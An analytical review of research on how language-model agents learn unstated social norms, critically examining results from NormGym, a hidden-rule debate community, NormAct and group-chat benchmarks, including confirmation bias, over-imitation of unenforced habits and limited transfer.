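The gap between knowing a norm and discovering it is biggest for queueing. Sol could stand in a zigzag queue when told to, but it seldom worked out the shape itself. Access norms are easier to discover because the café has only three doors and three seating areas, so a couple of penalties can be almost enough to identify the norm. A penalty for standing in the wrong place in a queue rules out one square and leaves many possible shapes. To find the right one, the newcomer has to look at where the others are standing, and Opus 5 seems to have been much better at this.

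The smaller differences are less reliable. Each model learned each norm only once, so the allocation scores rest on 11 attempts at learning. If all three tests of a norm succeed or fail together, as the previous section cautiously assumed, Sol's 18-point lead on allocation would be smaller than its standard error of about 20 points. Opus 5's overall lead of 11 points would be only slightly larger than its standard error of about 10. Its 46-point lead on queues would be about three times its standard error, so that lead is unlikely to be due to luck.

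Newer models have since succeeded all three leading models, but nobody seems to have published NormGym scores for the newer ones. The nearest guide is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players must discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Results* lists July 2026 scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and November scores of 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. Models that improved this much would probably do better in NormGym too. But players in ARC-AGI-3 learn from the results of their own moves, and the models tested in NormGym were already better at learning from their own mistakes than from those of others.

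### Learning stalls after 50 steps

Li and colleagues scored the newcomer's written belief at every step on the seven-point scale described in the previous section. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps, then levelled off well short of a perfect score. These models kept breaking the norm, so they were still getting penalties they could have learned from. The weaker models accumulated violations while their beliefs hardly improved.

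The last 150 steps added little. The flat average could mean that a model had partly learned every norm by step 50, or that it had fully learned some and made no progress on the rest.

The newcomer's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent penalised, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. The human participants, by contrast, said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

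Compliance is usable evidence of a norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner picked up most of its community's norms without seeing any sanctions, although it had a list of possible norms to choose from. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms*, Tan and Ong (2019) proposed that people treat norms as constraints shared by everyone in a setting, distinct from what each individual wants. A model built on this idea closely predicted how people inferred unstated norms from others' behaviour in two scenarios.

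But even a perfect learner would show some of the asymmetry that Li and colleagues found. The newcomer sees compliance at almost every step, so one more example should barely change its belief. When the newcomer acts on its belief, it is penalised mostly when that belief is wrong, so it usually learns something new from its own penalties. The scripted rule-breaker is penalised whether the newcomer's belief is right or wrong, and many of those penalties only confirm what the newcomer already believes. A fairer comparison would include only events that contradict the newcomer's current belief.

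### The 173 moves

In one example from Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol believed at step 40 of a run that agents must not move within a distance of 6 from anyone in another social group. In a room of 11 by 15 squares, that rule would forbid a large share of all movement. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without getting a red X. Sol kept its belief until step 96, when it was penalised for a move of its own.

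In NormGym every violation brings a penalty, so a single unmarked move of this kind disproves the belief. Perhaps Sol wasn't sure that the community punished every violation. That wouldn't rescue the belief, though. Even if only one violation in twenty led to a red X, the chance of seeing 173 violations in a row without one would be

$$0.95^{173} \approx 0.00014,$$

or about 1 in 7,000.

Li and colleagues call the case representative, but they don't report how often a model kept a belief that other agents' behaviour had disproved. They could measure this by turning each written belief into a program and running it on the record of those agents' moves.

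### Rules that the community doesn't have

Many of the final beliefs also contained rules that nobody enforced. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules, although the prompt refers to a single norm. Of its rules, 43% were spurious, meaning they were not part of the norm, and another 29% only repeated the model's instructions, such as avoiding collisions. GPT-5.6 Sol stated fewer rules, and 34% of them were correct or partly correct.

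In one run, the norm was a queue that bends left as it leads away from the counter. Opus 5 learned to join at the back, wait for the square ahead to clear and then move up. It also wrongly inferred that agents should leave by a particular route and keep out of areas around the queue, the doorways and a display. Keep-out areas like these made up 41% of its spurious rules, more than any other kind.

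The highest-scoring model, Opus 5, made up many rules. Part of the explanation is arithmetic, because if a belief contains five rules and the café has one norm, at most one of the five can state it in full. Caution also loses few points. A newcomer that avoids an imaginary forbidden zone loses 0.1 points for each extra step, but it still gets full marks for joint success if it finishes within 100 steps, as Opus 5 nearly always did. Avoiding everything that might be forbidden can even help, because what the norm actually forbids may be among the things avoided. Some of Opus 5's lead could therefore come from caution rather than a better understanding of the norm, and joint success doesn't distinguish between the two.

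Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, which reasoned with explicit probabilities, also adopted more false rules than real ones, so language models aren't the only learners that invent rules. Any learner that expects to find norms and has many possible ones to consider risks doing this.

### Did the models get a fair chance to learn from others?

The newcomer can track its own violations much more easily than those of other agents. When it breaks the norm, the text of the next prompt mentions the violation. The record of that step stays in the newcomer's memory for ten steps, and after that a separate list keeps up to five of its most recent older violations. The published prompt templates don't mention other agents' violations, so the newcomer has to spot a red X in the picture, which disappears at the next step.

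Li and colleagues' main text says that the models receive every agent's actions and sanctions in symbols, along with a lasting record of observed violations. In the templates, however, the memory holds the other agents' past positions but only the newcomer's own sanctions. If the models received these templates, a red X on another agent is not recorded unless the newcomer writes it into its reasoning or its belief. That could cause much of the gap between learning from its own penalties and learning from other agents' penalties.

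Sol's 90.7% result when told the norm doesn't settle this, because an agent that knows the norm doesn't need to notice red crosses. A simple check would be to add a line of text whenever anyone is penalised and keep it in memory for as long as records of the newcomer's own violations. If the gap then disappeared, the models' reasoning about others' mistakes would not have been the cause.

The short memory could also matter. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that memory can change a score enormously. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ignored the 173 moves. According to The Decoder, its score rose to 38.3% when the program around it kept its reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the older history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for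 the newer model when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the program also preserved its hidden reasoning. Better memory, as well as better models, may therefore partly explain the near-perfect scores quoted earlier.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write its theory of each game as a computer program and test the program's predictions against the history of play. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official set-up and 95.4% in this one, which included a second attempt at the games where it did worst. A NormGym newcomer with the same tools could have checked its rule about other groups against a log of every move in the café, and the first of the 173 moves would have contradicted the rule.

 

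Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. The ten-step window is full by step 10, but beliefs kept improving until about step 50, so the models could use the written belief to carry forward what they had learned. The 173 moves also came at about three per step, so Sol's record of recent positions held about thirty of them at any moment, and the current picture showed that the latest ones had brought no penalty. Sol could have lowered its confidence a little at each step without remembering anything older.

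### Do models look for evidence against their own beliefs?

Language models also hold on to wrong guesses when no community is involved. In the classic test, from 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12, which also fitted. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so every triple that fitted their guess fitted the real rule too. Only a triple that broke their guess, such as 1, 2, 3, could have shown them that it was too narrow.

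Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, tested twelve models on a version with words, where the hidden rule might be "animals" but the first examples were all vertebrates. The best model found the rule in 75% of games. Models that more often proposed examples fitting their current guess found the rule less often (the correlation between the share of such tests and the success rate was −0.78). *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that agents in a task with simple equations similarly settled early on a hypothesis and read new evidence as support for it.

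A newcomer with an overly strict belief about a norm is in the same position as Wason's participants. If it wrongly believes that it must keep away from other groups, and does so, it never gets a penalty for coming too close, so each step without a penalty seems to confirm the belief. It could test the belief by walking up to someone in a different shirt. A wrong guess carries no penalty in the number game, but in the café the newcomer would lose 20 points if the belief turned out to be true. A newcomer that thought the belief had a 50% chance of being true would expect to lose 10 points by testing it, as much as it earns for reaching a goal.

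The newcomer can test its belief that an action is forbidden by watching for another agent to take that action and seeing whether a red X appears. Ignoring other agents is a serious mistake because watching them lets the newcomer test its belief without taking the action itself.

Prompting may help with this. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) borrowed two techniques that psychologists had used on people. They asked the model either to propose a triple that was opposite in some way to its last one, or to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. Among models that reason at length before answering, the techniques raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Li and colleagues prompt the newcomer to update its belief about the norm at every step, but they don't ask it to look for an agent who breaks the supposed norm and goes unpunished.

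## Do agents learn the norm or copy the crowd?

The models in the previous section often inferred rules that nobody enforced. This mistake is easy to make in some communities because their members share habits as well as rules. Suppose everyone in an office signs emails with their initials and ends them with a smiley. Colleagues ignore any email without initials, but nobody minds a missing smiley, so the initials are a norm and the smiley is a habit. If every email a newcomer reads contains both, the newcomer can tell them apart only by seeing how people react when one is missing.

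Wynn and colleagues call this the attribution problem. They use "over-imitation" to mean copying behaviour that the community doesn't enforce. An over-imitator in this office would add initials and a smiley to every email and always get an answer. Its mistake would matter only if using smileys began to put the agent at a disadvantage, or if it started ignoring colleagues who left them out.

### What children copy

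The term comes from research on children. *Do children imitate even when it is costly?* (Zhao, Fong and colleagues, 2023) describes a classic experiment in which an adult pushed a stick into two openings of a box, although only the second opening led to the reward. When the box was transparent, making the first opening visibly useless, chimpanzees skipped it but children still copied both actions.

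Children who copy a useless action may be learning a norm. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) report that children often criticise a puppet that leaves out the useless action, as if it had done the task wrongly. Evans (2018) varied how many demonstrators performed a useless action and found that children aged four to six did not simply go along with a majority that performed it.

Wynn and colleagues draw their main comparison from a 2016 experiment by Keupp and others, in which preschoolers copied a useless action less when it destroyed someone else's belongings. Wynn and colleagues conclude that children, unlike language models, weigh the downsides of imitating.

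The evidence on children is more mixed than this comparison suggests. Zhao, Fong and colleagues classify the results of seven earlier studies in which copying put young children at a disadvantage. Five found that the children copied less faithfully, and two found that they kept copying. In the team's own experiment, 67 children watched an adult build a small tower from marshmallows and craft sticks, then take only the top marshmallow. The children could take home whatever they collected. Children told that the goal was to collect marshmallows still reproduced about 17 of the 24 actions over two trials, almost as many as children told that the goal was to build a tower. They collected 3.3 of the ten marshmallows on average, while another 30 children, who saw no demonstration, collected 4.6.

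The tasks also differ because a child can see through the transparent box that the first opening is useless. In Wynn and colleagues' community, the rule might be to include a lightning-bolt emoji, while one member habitually adds a star. Both are equally pointless, so the newcomer can't choose between them by knowing how the world works and has to use the other members' reactions.

### A debate with a hidden writing rule

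In the debate community described earlier, a newcomer running on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, joins two members running on GPT-5-nano. Each agent answers a question from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, on its own, and then all three discuss it for three rounds. The two members share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its latest message follows a hidden rule, and otherwise answer "No response."

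A run covers 50 questions. The newcomer always takes part in the final round of each question. In earlier rounds it either watches or takes part, and its chance of taking part rises from zero on the first question to 100% on the last.

Wynn and colleagues wrote 48 rules that a program can check automatically. They adapted 38 from a test of instruction-following, such as using a dagger symbol, staying under 30 words or beginning with "Great question!" The other ten use invented words. One requires every message to begin with "gramblix", and another requires "drendal" in place of "and".

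In the memory-only baseline, the newcomer's only help in finding the rule is a record of its last ten discussions, included in its prompt. Its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%, well below the accuracy in the control condition, where members share their reasoning unconditionally. Even Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, rarely followed the rule in this set-up.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory alone isn't enough. But the memory-only newcomer also lacks a hint, given to most of their other designs, that a hidden rule might explain why others won't engage. Its instructions only encourage it to restart the conversation, so a model could reasonably respond by being friendlier. Adding one sentence about a possible hidden rule to the memory-only prompt would show how much of the later improvement comes from the hint.

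### Four ways to find the rule

The other designs add a normative module, a second step in which a language model edits the newcomer's draft before the members see it. This model can be stronger than the newcomer itself. Wynn and colleagues tested four kinds:

- **Direct edit** shows the model transcripts of the members' conversations and asks it to make the draft consistent with their communication patterns. The model never has to state a rule.
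- **Infer and edit** has the model summarise the rule in one or two sentences, then edit the draft to fit the summary.
- **Theory of mind** has the model compare the members' messages with the newcomer's, write down its own belief and what it is unsure of, and guess what each member believes the rule is. It also rates how strongly each member seems to be teaching or enforcing the rule, and combines all this into a new guess.
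- **Contrastive** gives the model two sets of transcripts, one of members talking to each other and one of the newcomer getting refusals, and asks for the smallest rule that explains the difference. Later it checks its guess against new transcripts and revises it.

The most successful design was direct edit, which imitates style without inferring a rule. On average, 61.4% of its messages followed the rule. Results for infer and edit depended heavily on the underlying model, with 63.3% of messages following the rule for Gemma 4 31B but only 11.9% for GPT-5-nano and 5.9% for Qwen3 8B. Across all the modules, Gemma 4 31B averaged 68.5% and the other two models about 35%.

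Some kinds of rule were much easier than others.

| Kind of rule | Example | Messages that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | Include a check mark | 60.8% |
| Add an invented word | Begin with "gramblix" | about 45% |
| Use a word at least so many times | "Correct" at least twice | 41.8% |
| Control the whole message | Stay under 30 words | 31.7% |
| Replace a word with an invented one | "Drendal" for "and" | 30.1% |
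| Use a word an exact number of times | "True" exactly twice | 17.2% |

These averages come from the written analysis in the paper's appendix. A table of individual rules in the same appendix gives somewhat different figures and includes rules outside the 48. For example, the check-mark rule has a rate of 79.0% in the analysis and 54.5% in the table. The ordering is more reliable than the exact percentages.

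A low score doesn't always mean that the module failed to discover the rule. A model might correctly infer that it must write "true" exactly twice and still miscount. Giving the module the rule, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-5.6 Sol in NormGym, would separate failures to discover the rule from failures to follow it. Scores could also depend heavily on the required word. With direct edit, Qwen3 8B began its messages with "gramblix" 62.0% of the time when the rule required it, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when that was the required word.

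The prompts rule out some correct answers. The contrastive module's editing step includes the instruction "All output must be plain text with no special characters", but 16 of the 48 rules require a symbol or an emoji. This may explain some of that module's zero scores. The theory-of-mind prompts include advice to ignore differences in length, which is bad advice when the rule is to stay under 30 words.

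Wynn and colleagues also tested whether a more elaborate theory of mind would help, using Qwen3 8B and six rules. The standard module followed the rule 20.0% of the time, with a standard error of 14.8 percentage points. It could have produced these figures by almost always following one of the six rules and hardly ever following the others. Having the module guess what the members thought of the newcomer raised the rate by 1.1 points.

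### When members have habits of their own

In the over-imitation experiment, individual members also had habits that nobody enforced, such as adding a star or using the word "side". Wynn and colleagues counted how often the newcomer copied any of these habits. Modules that followed the rule more often also copied more habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the rule. The theory-of-mind and contrastive modules, which attend more to refusals, did somewhat better.

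The comparison between habits and the rule needs some care, because copying any one of several habits counts. Suppose there are three habits, and a module copies each of them 40% of the time, just as it follows the rule 40% of the time. It will copy at least one habit in

$$1 - 0.6^3 \approx 78\%$$

of its messages, assuming that it copies each independently. A module can therefore copy habits twice as often as it follows the rule without preferring them. The link between following rules and copying habits is also partly expected, since a module that is bad at inserting symbols will do little of either.

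Copying a harmless habit can be sensible. If the newcomer thinks there is a 20% chance that members require the star, leaving it out risks a refusal, while including it takes almost no effort. A high copying rate by itself therefore doesn't show that the newcomer believes the star is required.

The modules' written guesses are better evidence. In one run, the rule was to include a lightning bolt. The theory-of-mind module's guess included this rule, but it also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", and gave each a purpose, such as marking paragraphs or secondary points. A contrastive module did worse in a community where the rule was to include a star. Its guess was that every message must contain "velmish".

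To see why these modules struggle, consider a newcomer that is unsure whether the lightning bolt or the star is the rule.

| The newcomer's message contains | Members' reaction | What the newcomer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | "No response." | At least one is probably required |
| Both | They share their reasoning | At least one may be required |
| Only the star | "No response." | The star is not enough |
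| Only the lightning bolt | They share their reasoning | The star is not required |

The last two messages would answer the question, but a newcomer that copies everything never sends them. The contrastive module at first lacks the same evidence, because the newcomer's early messages contain neither symbol. When the module compares these messages with the members' messages, the star stands out as much as the lightning bolt.

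If exactly one of four features is the rule, the newcomer could find it in two messages. It could include two of the features in the first message, learn from the reply which pair contains the rule, and then test one feature from that pair. But none of the published prompts includes an instruction to leave something out to see what happens, and the editing step adds everything in the current guess to every message.

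The modules could also have learned from differences between the members without running any tests. If only one member uses the star, the other member's messages show that the community accepts messages without it. The theory-of-mind prompt even asks for features present in every member's message, so that module had less reason to include the star and the other habits. However, the program pools the members' replies without names, so the model can't easily track who does what.

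### Does the word limit test selectivity?

Copying had almost no downside in that experiment, so Wynn and colleagues ran another in which it had a large one. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the members long-winded habits. One habit was to open with a Shakespearean sonnet, another was to write a series of alliterative sentences from A to Z before answering, and a third was to set out at least twelve numbered steps.

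A newcomer can't copy much of this within the word limit. A sonnet takes more than 100 words and 26 four-word sentences take 104, so an agent that copied both would have no room left for its answer.

Exam accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, lost over half of each with every module. Wynn and colleagues infer that the newcomers kept copying the habits and ran out of room. The drops were largest for the combinations that had copied most in the earlier experiment, which supports this explanation.

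But the falling scores are indirect evidence of copying, because the long habits could also have lowered them by adding irrelevant text to the transcripts. When members open with a sonnet, the transcripts become much longer, which makes a single lightning bolt harder to notice and the useful reasoning harder to find. A newcomer might therefore do worse even if it copied no habits.

Speidel (2021) describes a similar problem in research on children. Adding useless actions to a demonstration makes it longer and harder to process, so a change in what children copy may reflect memory load as well as their views about which actions matter.

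The word limit was not entirely new either, because the newcomer's standard instructions already include keeping its final response under 200 words. In the experiment with the word limit, the modules were also told about it, and long habits replaced short ones. These changes happened together, so it is unclear which of them caused the drop in scores.

A simple control would be to keep the sonnets and remove the limit. If the scores still fell, the long transcripts would be at least part of the cause. Counting the sonnets in the newcomer's own messages would measure copying directly. A selective agent should stop writing sonnets when the limit applies, even if it still can't find the lightning bolt.

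### NormGym's distractor test

Li and colleagues found much less interference from habits. For eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100% in both the familiar café and a new layout, they gave every scripted agent an extra habit that never brought a penalty. If the norm concerned how or when to move, the habit was that all the agents left by the same door. If it concerned access to places or the allocation of doors and seats, the habit was waiting one turn after each move.

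Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms, but its performance fell on the other two, which both forbade the use of a particular door. Li and colleagues report that Sol never mistook the habit, "move once, then wait", for the norm. However, their appendix describes a case in which the bottom door was forbidden and Sol inferred false rules about queueing and right of way from the other agents' pauses, missing the rule about the door.

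The six perfect scores for joint success don't show that Sol ignored the habits, because NormGym's joint success measure doesn't penalise copying them. If Sol had paused after every move, a 24-step route would have taken about 48 steps, well within the limit of 100. Sol would have lost 2.4 points for the extra steps but kept its perfect score for joint success.

The shared exit door has the opposite problem. In tests of movement norms, the newcomer's errand specifies which door it must leave by. If the others used a different door, Sol would fail the errand by copying them, so it had a strong reason not to, whatever it had learned about the norm.

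The choice of norms also affects the result. Li and colleagues included only norms that Sol had already learned perfectly, and none of the queueing norms that it found hardest. A habit might do more damage when the real norm is hard to find. But some perfect scores are partly luck, so a second attempt will sometimes go worse even without a habit to distract Sol. If Sol had a 90% chance of repeating each perfect score independently, the chance of at least two failures among the eight would be about 19%. Running the same eight norms again without the habits would show how much of the drop the habits caused.

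### How both results could be right

Much of the apparent conflict arises because Wynn and colleagues counted copied habits, while Li and colleagues counted tasks completed without violations. If its edits worked, the module that tried to put a lightning bolt, a star, "side" and "velmish" in every message would satisfy the lightning-bolt rule each time. By a measure like Li and colleagues', it would seem to have learned the norm. Sol might also have copied some of the pauses without losing any marks.

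The difference in models may also matter, because GPT-5.6 Sol is far stronger than the three models whose module scores Wynn and colleagues analyse in detail. But in their experiment, the modules that followed rules best also copied most, so a stronger model would not necessarily be more selective. Nobody has reported Sol's results in the debate community.

NormGym also gives the newcomer more precise feedback. A red X appears immediately after a forbidden move, so a newcomer that takes two steps in a row without getting one has evidence that pausing isn't required. It will probably do this in its first few turns, before it picks up the habit of pausing. The reply "No response." applies to a whole message, so if the newcomer leaves out both the lightning bolt and the star, it can't tell which omission caused the refusal.

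The newcomer in the café can also see another agent punished, which never happens in the debate. But models learn little from other agents' penalties (see the previous section), so seeing them may help Sol less than feedback on its own moves.

Copying is also easier in text than in movement. An agent can add both a star and a lightning bolt to the same message, and language models are very good at imitating a style they have just read. In a café, an agent has one move per turn, so copying someone else's route or pauses can interfere with its own errand. That gives it a reason to ignore a habit even if it hasn't worked out that the habit is optional.

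### Swapping the rule and the habit

The clearest way to test whether an agent has learned the norm or copied the crowd would be to use two communities whose members behave identically but punish different things. NormGym's 50 norms already include two that would work, "leave by the left door" and "wait after every move". Members of both communities would follow both norms, but the first community would penalise only leaving by another door, and the second would penalise only moving twice in a row. The newcomer would have to be free to choose its exit.

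One scripted agent would ignore both behaviours, so that the newcomer could see which one brought a red X when ignored. After the newcomer had learned, the experimenter would measure how often it kept to each behaviour when another door was nearer. The rates in this table are invented to show what different agents would do.

| Newcomer | Keeps to the enforced behaviour | Keeps to the unenforced behaviour | Difference |
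|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the norm | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Copies the crowd | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Learns neither | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

The first two agents would get about the same joint success score, NormGym's usual measure. The difference between the two rates distinguishes them, and the swap prevents an agent from getting a high average just because it notices doors more easily than pauses. The habit would also lower an agent's score slightly, because every needless pause or longer route loses points.

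The debate community could have the same design, with the lightning bolt as the rule in one version and the star in the other. Running GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma 4 31B in both environments would show whether the model or the setting matters more. The debate could also include a third member who sometimes forgets one of the symbols. When the lightning bolt is the rule, the newcomer would then see this member get an answer without the star but "No response." without the lightning bolt. If models copied only the required symbol when that member was present, but copied both otherwise, much of the copying Wynn and colleagues found would come from the lack of visible sanctions. If models still copied both symbols when doing so put them at a disadvantage, they would be failing to use the evidence that distinguishes a norm from a habit.

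## Does norm learning carry over to new places, new norms and real conventions?

A newcomer that has distinguished the norm from the habit in one café may still have learned something that holds only there. Its learning could carry over if it can follow the same norm in another building, gets better at discovering unfamiliar norms, or can cope with people's real conventions. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

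### The same norm in another building

NormGym has ten floor plans, including a bank, a library and a hospital. Li and colleagues assign each norm one building other than the café. After the three tests in the café, they give the newcomer three more in that building.

| Agent | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new building |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
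| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, convolutional network | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, simpler network | 8.0% | 2.0% |

Opus 5 lost only six of its 150 tests. This makes sense because a language model can still use a belief it has written down when it moves to a new place, such as a bank, where "leave by the left door" means the same thing.

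The losses were uneven. Gemini's whole decline came from queueing norms, where its score fell from 37.5% to 14.6%. Sol's score on access norms, such as which doors agents may use, fell from 69.4% to 44.4%. When Li and colleagues told Sol the access norms, it scored 100% in both places, so the new buildings didn't make them harder to follow. Some of Sol's beliefs may have described a forbidden area by its position in the café, which would be easy to check by searching the saved beliefs for café coordinates. Chance may also have played a part, since there are only 12 access norms.

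The reinforcement-learning agents had no written belief to carry to new places. Li and colleagues trained a separate agent on each norm, and the better design, which scans the map with small filters, fell from 19 successes in 150 tests to three in new places. Most of this drop was probably because the agents couldn't find their way. Agents of the same design that trained without penalties completed the task 98.3% of the time in the café but only 34.3% elsewhere. If an agent can't reach the library door, the test doesn't show whether it would have avoided the wrong door.

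Li and colleagues also tried rewarding these agents for every step towards their goal. In the café, task success rose from 16.0% to 54.7%, while joint success fell from 12.7% to 7.3%. The agents moved about more, but they didn't respect the norms any better.

### Can training teach a model to discover norms?

An agent that follows one norm everywhere still has to learn each new norm from scratch. Li and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) could improve the general skill of learning norms. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that reads images and text, on 33 of NormGym's norms and kept the other 17 for the test.

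The study compared four training tasks. In norm selection, the model reads the record of an interaction and picks the norm from a list. In compliant action, it chooses the next move, which counts as correct only if it is on one of the quickest routes the norm permits. In norm judgment, it decides whether another agent's proposed move would break the norm. The fourth task is an equal mix of compliant action and norm judgment.

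For each prompt, the model produced four answers, and a program gave each one a reward $r_i$, roughly 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training made an answer more or less likely according to how it compared with the other three:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

If one answer out of four is right, $A_i$ is 1 for that answer and −1/3 for each wrong one. If all four are wrong, $A_i$ is zero for every answer and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

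| Training task | Accuracy on that task, before and after | Joint success in NormGym | Task success in NormGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Norm selection | 16.6%, 47.0% | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Compliant action | 26.0%, 55.7% | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Norm judgment | 53.4%, 79.9% | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Action and judgment | 39.7%, 70.2% | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The model improved a good deal at every task it practised, including on norms it hadn't trained on, but little of this carried over to the full test. With 17 norms and three tests of each, 13.7% is seven successes out of 51, which could come from as few as three norms. Some successes may also have come from lucky routes, like those of the agents trained without penalties. But higher task success doesn't explain the result by itself, because training on action alone raised task success almost as much and produced only one joint success.

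The comparison between tasks isn't entirely fair. Before the main training, three of the four models learned to imitate successful runs by other language models. The norm-judgment model skipped this stage, which may be why it didn't get better at errands. The results also don't include a score for a model that stopped after the imitation stage, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from imitation.

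Fine-tuning barely improved learning from other agents. The model trained on both action and judgment correctly judged another agent's move 83.6% of the time when shown a single moment, but during a full run it hardly revised its belief after seeing others penalised or complying. Training graded only the moves and judgments in that task, not the written belief, so little pushed the model towards better beliefs.

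These results all come from a model with four billion parameters, and Li and colleagues trained a separate copy for each family of norms. For example, they trained one copy on eight access norms and tested it on four other access norms. So the study doesn't test whether training on norms about doors helps with norms about queues, or whether a larger model would gain more.

### Familiar conventions with nobody to learn from

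Work on real conventions has often started instead with norms that an agent should know before it enters an environment. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) built three small text worlds set around a playground, a superhero and a clerk. In the superhero world, the agent must stop a bank robbery, and beating the informant is quicker than doing him a favour.

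The agent judged conduct using a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Goofus misbehaves and Gallant sets a good example. At each step, the classifier's output could change which action the agent preferred. Al Nahian and colleagues were therefore testing whether norms learned from the comic could guide an agent in a bank robbery scenario. No community enforced any norms, so the agent had no local customs to learn.

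NormAct, the set of 550 simulated scenes described in the section on measurement, tests language-model planners instead of the classifier. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on eleven kinds of everyday task, with 50 scenes of each. The planner sees the scene from its own viewpoint and has up to three rounds of actions to reach a goal. It can see cues such as a marked crossing or an ongoing conversation, but its instructions don't mention the norm. Giving the planner a broad reminder raised joint success from 20.3% to 34.5%, and giving it the exact rule raised joint success to 50.6%.

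Compliance varied widely between tasks. Without a reminder, planners avoided interrupting a conversation in 68.7% of trials, but they never washed a used dish or put a mop back. The instruction in the dish task says that the agent is hungry and wants to eat the bread on the table. A planner that eats the bread and stops has followed the instruction literally, but the dirty plate is scored as a violation. Some of the zeros may therefore reflect a literal reading of the instruction more than ignorance of the norm. Stating the rule raised compliance in the dish task to 42.7%.

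Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro several kinds of help to find out what it was missing.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Kept the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

On these figures, the planner knows the norms and fails to notice when one applies. That conclusion needs some qualification.

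The descriptions sometimes come close to stating the norm. For example, the one for private bedrooms includes the advice to "consider whether you should enter". Zhao and colleagues also did not check whether the norms retrieved from the database were relevant to the scene, so those norms may have failed to help because they were the wrong ones.

### Should a test use arbitrary norms or familiar ones?

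NormAct can't measure learning from a community because it has no community. NormGym has one, but its norms are arbitrary, so an agent can't use much of the background knowledge that a real newcomer would. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) gives an example of how much that knowledge could matter. Where harvests can fail, splitting the crop spreads the risk between landowner and labourer, so a newcomer who understands farming might guess that they split the crop, but couldn't guess the shares. In a survey of over 300 Indian villages, almost everyone in a village used the same terms, but the terms differed even between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

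For many customs, circumstances narrow the options and the community settles on one of them. A test with purely arbitrary rules doesn't measure whether a model can narrow the options sensibly, so it may underestimate how well the model would do in a real village.

The usual defense of silly rules is that tests with familiar norms can't show whether an agent has learned a norm or is recalling it from training. Wynn and colleagues add that norms vary too much between groups, and change too fast, for training data to capture them.

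Two tests set in group chats come closer to combining the approaches. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) uses plausible customs, such as answering bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy. It includes a scenario only if a baseline model broke the custom when it hadn't seen the group follow it. In the 38 remaining scenarios, eight models followed the custom 33.2% of the time on average, and 46.1% when the prompt mentioned that a local norm might apply.

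That hint raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 36.8% to 84.2% and Claude Fable 5 from 47.4% to 81.6%, though it made Mistral Medium 3.1 worse. Much of the difficulty for the two strongest models was that they didn't look for a norm. NormGym's newcomer always gets such a hint. Gemini's gain calls for some caution because the baseline model was also a Gemini and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the answers. The scenarios also end after one reply, so nobody reacts to a mistake.

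*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) added reactions and arranged 14 customs in opposing pairs, so that a model's usual manner would be wrong for one group in each pair. Average compliance across six models was 99.3% in groups that used informal address and 64.3% in groups that used formal address, so background knowledge evidently can hinder compliance as well as help it.

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make fewer mistakes after their first one if others had demonstrated the custom more often before it (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The four open models showed no such correlation. Easier customs could explain the pattern, since they would both delay the first mistake and reduce later ones, but they should have affected the open models too.

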